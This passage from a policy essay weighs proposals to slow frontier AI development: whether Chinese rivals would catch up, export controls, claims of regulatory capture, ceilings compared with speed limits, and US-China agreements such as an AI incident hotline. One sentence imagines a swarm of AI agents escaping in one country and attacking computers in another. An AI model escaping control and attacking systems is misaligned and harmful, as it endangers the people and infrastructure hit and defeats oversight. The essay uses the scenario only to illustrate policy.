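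These buyers seem to have moved for price and convenience, not to escape safety rules, and no law yet imposed very demanding ones. A limit on frontier models might cause little extra leakage among customers who don't need the best model, but it would matter more for those who do. If Chinese models are six months behind and a limit stops American models from improving for a year, the Chinese models would catch up after six months and be ahead for the remaining six.

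That calculation assumes that the followers keep moving at their own speed, but some of their progress depends on the leaders. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If much of these companies' progress comes from copying, a slower leader would also slow them, but nobody outside the companies knows how much does.

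Amodei would address leakage by restricting China's access to chips to preserve the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies three export-control bills that he supports, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, and agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. It is hard to say how long a pause that lead would allow. A few months would be enough for a 90-day wait but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment.

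### Who gains from a limit

Critics suspect that the companies asking for limits expect to benefit from them. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei asked for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. An established company can pay for auditors, lawyers and months of testing that a new competitor can't afford.

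Investors didn't seem worried that the limits would hurt Anthropic. Parekh reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei published his November essay. Investors may have expected the limits to protect Anthropic from rivals, or been reassured that a careful company would avoid a disaster. But the price had been volatile since the shares were first sold, so one morning's gain is weak evidence for either explanation.

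The best reply to the critics is that a company that mainly wanted protection would try to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one and to limit its liability, and Amodei opposes both in the passages Mowshowitz quotes. He wants federal law to be mostly a floor, with states free to go further, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The bills before Congress could also exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does by covering only about five developers. A danger can be real even if the person warning about it would profit from the remedy, and the plaintiffs in the antitrust case don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

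This reply is persuasive about the essay but less so about Anthropic's lobbying, because the leaked draft bill would arguably have made it harder to keep dangerous models off the market. Legislators can look at which companies a given limit would help without settling the question of motive.

Suppose a leader scores 100 on a measure of capability, its nearest rival scores 90, and both gain 20 points a year. The rival is six months behind. If a law caps capability at 105, the leader reaches the cap after three months and the rival after nine, and from then on they are equal. If the law instead halves everyone's speed, the leader stays 10 points ahead, but the rival now needs a year to cover that distance. A uniform speed limit therefore prolongs the advantage that a ceiling would eliminate. Altman and Brockman proposed something like a ceiling, though one that rises. Amodei's waiting period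 is closer to a speed limit, but it would most hinder whichever company used its newest models most heavily for research, which may well be the leader.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Amodei's third step depends on the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, and the two governments have agreed on little that would affect the pace of development. In signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, both recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

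The newest step came in September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit and the White House announced measures to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the measures in a footnote. A hotline could be very useful if a swarm of AI agents escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other, because each government would need to know quickly that the attack was an accident.

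It does not commit either country to train models more slowly, and it would not reveal whether either had slowed down. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. By then each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a new frontier model or answering customers' questions. Until inspectors or some new technical method can tell the difference, each government would have to trust what the other said. Amodei is asking for this cooperation while asking Congress to tighten the controls on China's chips, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that the limits are only about safety.
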